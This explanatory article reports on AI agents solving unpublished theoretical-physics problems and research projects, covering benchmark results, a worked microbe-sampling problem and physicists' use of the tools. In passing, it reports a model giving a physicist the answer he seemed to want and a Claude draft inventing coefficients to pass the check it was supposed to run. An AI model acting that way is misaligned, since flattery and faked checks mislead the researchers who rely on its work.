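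One problem is to calculate the "Page time" of a "black string" in a four-dimensional spacetime. A black string is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension, and its Page time is roughly the moment when information starts to come out of it. Raju and others had already published the calculation for five dimensions. A solver has to find the earlier paper, adapt its equations and solve them on a computer, taking care near the points where they break down. Raju needed about a day, although he had co-written the paper. Chandra and colleagues estimate that few other physicists could have solved the problem before today's agents existed, and that those few would have needed several days.

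The researchers describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known methods. The answers are new and sometimes publishable, but none is important. The problems resemble Schwartz's second-year problems in this respect, though they are much smaller than his C-parameter calculation. Their subjects range from bacteria and flowing liquids to quantum materials and gravity. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

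The secrecy was good but not perfect. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that some material leaked to the companies that make the models.

### Tools and grading

An agent received each problem without hints and could write and run programs. In one version of the test it could also search the web, as a working physicist would. The other version had no web access, which showed how much the agent could do from memory. Most problems had an eight-hour limit.

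The graders looked only at the final answer. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the researchers usually asked for numbers instead. For example, one contributor asked how fast axions, hypothetical low-mass particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The researchers added specific values for the axion's mass and speed and graded the two resulting numbers.

Grading this way denies credit to a fluent derivation that reaches a wrong answer. But a faulty derivation can still pass if its errors cancel, as they did when Claude's December draft for Schwartz reproduced the known logarithms with the wrong jet functions. That is less likely here because the agents didn't know the answers and couldn't adjust their work to match them.

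### A problem about missing microbes

One of the shorter problems needs only a few lines. It asks how much water, say, a biologist must sample to detect a species of microbe whose numbers fluctuate. The population X follows the equation

$$dX=X\left[1-\left(\frac{X}{K}\right)^{\theta}\right]dt+\sqrt{\sigma}\,X\,dW$$

The first term makes the population grow when it is small and shrink when it is large. K sets the size at which growth stops, and θ controls how sharply crowding slows it. The last term adds random environmental fluctuations of strength σ. For each of θ = 1 and θ = 2, the solver must choose K and σ so that the population has a long-run mean and variance of 1. A sample of volume V then contains a random number of cells, VX on average. The solver must find how much larger the sample has to be for θ = 2 than for θ = 1 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one cell.

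The fluctuations eventually settle into a steady pattern, in which the probability of finding a population of size x is proportional to

$$x^{\,2/\sigma-2}\exp\left[-\frac{2}{\sigma\theta}\left(\frac{x}{K}\right)^{\theta}\right]$$

For θ = 1, the required mean and variance give σ = 1 and K = 2, and the expression becomes e^(−x). For θ = 2, a computer has to find the values, which are about σ = 1.26 and K = 2.32. The probability is then proportional to x^(−0.41) e^(−0.147x²).

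A sample misses the species with probability e^(−VX). The average of this probability over all population sizes must equal 5%. For θ = 1 the average is 1/(1 + V), so V is 19. For θ = 2, V is about 61.3, so the biologist needs a sample about 3.2 times as large as for θ = 1.

When θ is 2, crowding cuts off the occasional population booms. To have the same mean and variance as the other population without those booms, this one must spend more of its time close to zero, where a small sample is likely to find nothing. A solver who assumed that equal means and variances gave equal answers would incorrectly get a ratio of 1.

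Some of the other problems take far more work. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about half a million tokens for the microbe problem and 152 million for the black string problem on the version with web search.

### From 60% to 49 out of 50

At a colloquium in September, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. By the time he and his colleagues finished the full set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. The increase is an imperfect measure of progress because the September results were preliminary and the collection was still growing.

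Astra's answers to the remaining problems differed from the human solutions, so the researchers showed it those solutions to see where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked and found subtle errors in their own work, and once they had corrected them, Astra's answers matched. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) called this the most remarkable part of the study. In December 2025, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 would eventually give Schwartz the answer he seemed to want.

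The rise from nearly 90% to 49 out of 50 means that roughly one expert answer in ten had been wrong. The experts had less reason to check these answers than ones they meant to publish, so this doesn't show that a tenth of the literature is wrong. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, it would probably have gone unnoticed.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Cost of all 50 with web search |
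|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

Astra cost about $2.40 per correct answer. Each agent attempted each of the 50 problems only once, and an agent with a true success rate a little over 90% could plausibly score 49. The three-point gap between Astra and Claude could therefore be luck, but the gap between those two and the other agents is too large to be luck.

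The models performed about as well without web access, even on problems that depended on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the theoretical physics literature.

With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which no agent solved. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, using at most five terms and round numbers as coefficients. The solution also involves some play on the wording of the question. The researchers kept the problem because physicists sometimes have to work out a law from imprecise data and bend some rules to do so.

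The weaker agents, Gemini and GLM, both found the paper on the five-dimensional black string and used its formulas unchanged for the four-dimensional problem. Claude made a similar mistake with the jet functions in December 2025, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra both avoided this one.

Astra's success on TheoPhysEval looks much less odd next to corrected scores on other physics tests, on which the same generation of models had seemed to do badly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six widely used tests and found that most of the supposed errors they audited came from wrong reference answers, faulty grading or unclear questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections, though removing questions the researchers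 couldn't repair may have helped a little.

Raju told Kagan-Kans that he will not make a second version. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he said. Anything harder would be an open research question, and nobody could grade the answer.

### Tests of whole projects

Physicists rarely start with a problem as clearly defined as the one about microbes. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and worked out how to express that question mathematically. Two other tests from that autumn start at an earlier stage of the research process.

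*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., November 2026) gave agents 56 research projects that 42 physicists had already carried out, chosen from 182 submissions. Eighteen of the projects had led to published papers, four of them in *Nature*. The physicists reported spending more than 8,000 hours on the projects in total, or about 140 hours per project, compared with roughly a day for a TheoPhysEval problem.

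Each agent received a brief like the one a supervisor gives at the start of a project. It gave the goal and perhaps some directions to explore, but not the method. The agent had ten hours to read the literature, make a plan, do the calculations or analyse the data, and write a paper. A program checked the numbers. A second AI agent then assessed the paper and the record of the work against criteria written by the physicist who had done the original project. To pass, an attempt had to get the numbers right and meet every criterion the physicist considered essential.

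Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate of any agent, 27.4% of its attempts, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 23.2%, but the gap is too small to show which is better. Claude got all the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, but about two in five of those still failed on some essential point.

The physicists then read through all 168 attempts by Astra, in a slightly less intensive setting, to find out why it had failed. Nine of its failures turned out to be the graders' fault, which raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. Among the failures:

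- 48% involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough
- 34% involved poor physical intuition
- 27% involved trouble finding or using the literature
- 26% involved not following the instructions

Some failures had several causes. Wrong calculations and gaps in the agent's knowledge of physics were less common.

A typical lapse in rigour was a circular check, in which the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Schwartz had seen this a year earlier, when Claude invented coefficients to satisfy the condition it was supposed to test. Poor intuition often meant missing what mattered. An agent might understand every source of error in an experiment but not see which was largest, or keep adjusting the wrong setting while looking for a bug.

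The grading has weaknesses, since an AI judged the papers. You et al. checked it by having the same AI grade the physicists' own papers, where available, which scored 96.2% on average. A second AI grader, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the first on nearly all of Astra's attempts but was more lenient with other Claude models. The published scores come from an OpenAI model, so this leniency can't explain why Claude came first.

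In October, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported similar difficulties in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*. They used 50 published studies, mostly about how atoms and solids respond to very intense or very short pulses of light. They gave agents the research question and physical setting from each study and let them decide which calculations would answer the question. The agents had no internet access and had between half an hour and 12 hours to finish.

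Mao and colleagues graded each attempt in two ways. They scored it out of 10 using twenty specific criteria, such as setting up the right equations or identifying a feature in a spectrum. They also rated its "closure", or how far the investigation as a whole had answered the question, on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 3, the evidence supported the main conclusion, but gaps remained in the checks or in the conditions under which the conclusion held. At level 4, nothing essential was missing.

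Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, averaged 6.29 out of 10 and reached level 4 in 32.7% of its attempts. It met 86% of the criteria for setting up a problem but only 53% of those for explaining the mechanism behind the result. Across all the models, 229 attempts scored at least 8 out of 10, but 36% of those left the argument incomplete.

In one task, the agents had to explain how the angle at which an electron leaves an atom changes with the intensity of a laser. Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated the curves, then described some that rose, or rose and then fell, as falling steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol explained the curves correctly but didn't follow up a warning in its own calculations that its simplified model might not hold for the strongest laser fields. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was the only one to reach level 4. It found and corrected its own sign error in an angle, explained the effect and identified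 where its explanation stopped being valid.

Claude Opus 5 had three tries at each task. It reached level 4 at least once on half of the tasks and every time on 18%. If its average success rate had applied equally to every try, the figures would have been about 70% and 3.5%. So the model could do some kinds of investigation fairly reliably and others hardly at all. A physicist who doesn't know which kind a new project is would still have to check the model's work every time.

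This test also relied on an AI grader. When physicists reviewed a selection of its judgements, they agreed with 82% of them.

Neither test requires an agent to choose a research question. Mao and colleagues specify the question completely, and the briefs in FrontierPhysics come from projects that a physicist had already thought worth doing. An agent that passed every task would have shown that it can turn someone else's idea into a finished paper, but it might still lack the taste to choose a good question itself.

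### Schwartz's forecast

In March, Schwartz had predicted that language models would reach the level of a new physics PhD or a postdoc by March 2027. For calculations, they reached that level early. A new PhD in one branch of physics could not have solved 49 of the TheoPhysEval problems in a few hours each, and probably couldn't have done so in a year.

But doctoral students spend their later years on more open-ended problems. FrontierPhysics comes closer to that kind of work, and doctoral students were among the people who supplied its projects. By this measure, the models of autumn 2026 had not yet reached the level of a new PhD. It is hard to say how far short they fell, because nobody gave new PhDs the same briefs and ten-hour limit. The physicists' own papers scored well but had taken months.

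The trend favours Schwartz. On FrontierPhysics, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, passed 9.5% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, passed 27.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.1% and GPT-6 Astra 23.2%. Scores roughly tripled in a single generation of models, so they may be much higher by March. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, is not among the 22 models tested. The test on which models have visibly improved is also the most demanding of these tests, since Opus 5 passed less than a third as often on FrontierPhysics as it reached full closure in the October test.

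When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is just as interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents aren't good at this, which suggests that progress here might be slower. They admit that they have no measurements and that other physicists may have found otherwise.

### How leading theorists now work

By November some of the most prominent physicists were using these tools. Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, had credited Claude Opus in recent papers, according to Kagan-Kans. Juan Maldacena, whose work underlies much of the research on gravity and quantum theory, had acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers that year. He told Kagan-Kans that he used them to search the literature and do calculations, and that more and more physicists found them useful for calculations "that in the past were maybe too long".

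Andreas Karch, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, keeps agents running almost around the clock. "I always have it do something," he said. Karch had contributed one of the TheoPhysEval answers that Astra found to be wrong. He now gives it one of his old papers every day, and it comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI provides his expensive ChatGPT subscription free because it likes physicists to use its models. The free subscription is a reason for some caution about his enthusiasm, but anyone can check whether a published formula contains an error.

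A Turkish physicist wrote in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original work had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. His thesis is old, so the model may have seen the results during training, which makes the unpublished problems better evidence.

The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (2026) reported that Schwartz, in a second essay for Anthropic published on 1 October, described using Claude on 36 hard problems in 18 fields over three months. On the same day he publicly released BootLoops, the set of research tools he had built with Claude. His rate was nearly three problems a week, whereas the C-parameter paper took two weeks. This is the first sign of how far the gain extends beyond one project, but the problems differ too much in kind and size to calculate a new speedup.

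High-energy theory submissions to arXiv also rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026, the Chinese science outlet Guokr (2026) reports. Annual growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years, according to Fanpu (2026), another Chinese outlet. These figures don't measure the quality of the extra papers.

The results of his own test unsettled Raju, who slept badly for a couple of nights out of astonishment, excitement and fear. Guokr reports that he has stopped taking on doctoral students for now. He and his colleagues no longer think it appropriate to give beginners such problems unless everyone understands that the point is to work through them, not to get the answer.

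The researchers also worry about money. Theory has always been cheap, which let physicists in poorer countries and universities compete. A price of three dollars a problem is low enough for them to keep competing, but the researchers expect more advanced work to cost much more, and not everyone will have an arrangement with OpenAI like Karch's.

### Will physics follow mathematics?

In mathematics, agents had solved famous open problems by the autumn. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics. Guokr puts physics about 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Others think the difference is more lasting. Kagan-Kans argues that physics may take a different path because experiment ties it to the real world, and because its biggest questions are so open that nobody knows how much AI can help. A New York Times article by Kenneth Chang (2026),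 which a Russian site translated, also describes physics as different.

In September OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can become infinite in a finite time. This settled a question for which a foundation had offered a million dollars and which no experiment could have answered. But the equations treat water as perfectly smooth, while real water is made of molecules, so they stop being accurate before anything becomes infinite. Finding out what water does under such extreme conditions still requires observations or a better theory.

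Another million-dollar problem is to prove that Yang–Mills theory, the framework that describes gluons, makes sense in four dimensions and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI proved the first half in 1,147 pages. Physicists had used the theory successfully for decades and assumed it made sense. According to Guokr, many therefore saw the proof as confirming what they already believed.

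These cases show that a proof can settle a question about a theory without telling physicists much about nature. But much of a theorist's work is about theories, so the cases don't show that physics is safe from AI. The C-parameter calculation, the gluon formula and all 50 TheoPhysEval problems needed no new experiment. In each, the physicist accepts a theory and works out what follows from it. Fanpu makes the same distinction when it argues that AI takes over first wherever there is a clear way to judge the answer.

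Experiments are also a way to check results, though a slower and more expensive one. Once a collaboration has published its data, an agent can test ideas against them as well as a person can. When a new experiment is needed, human theorists have to wait for it too. The need for experiments is a good reason to expect discoveries about nature to come more slowly than theorems, but it doesn't give people an advantage over machines during the wait.

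*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) makes a better case for a human advantage, arguing that the hardest part of physics is deciding what to leave out. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons in a strong magnetic field behave together as if they carried fractions of a charge. A direct calculation would have involved more interacting electrons than any computer could handle. Laughlin instead guessed the form of their joint quantum state from its symmetry and from how it should behave in extreme cases. The guess was correct, and he won a Nobel Prize for the work.

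GPT-5.2 also guessed its gluon formula, but people had already chosen the special case in which a simple answer existed, whereas Laughlin had to find the simplification himself. Astra's failures of intuition in FrontierPhysics suggest that it still lacked much of this skill, since it often had the relevant knowledge of physics but didn't identify which part mattered. Newer models generally passed more of the projects than older ones, but You and colleagues analysed only Astra's failures in this detail, so it isn't clear whether intuition had improved.

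The argument from experiment is weakest in quantum gravity, where experiments are hardest to do. Physicists would need machines far beyond present technology to observe quantum effects of gravity directly. Human theorists have therefore worked for decades without experiments to test their theories, relying on consistency and on one another's judgement.

On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. The theory does not assume a fixed spacetime, a feature theorists have long wanted. According to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026), Chandrasekaran developed several of the calculations and proofs with Astra, using about 400 million tokens. That is more than ten times as many as Astra needed for all 50 TheoPhysEval problems.

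Physicists were disagreeing about the paper within days. They can check its proofs, perhaps with the help of other models, and may find that some fail. If the proofs hold, physicists will know that the theory is consistent, but they will have no experiment to test whether it is true.
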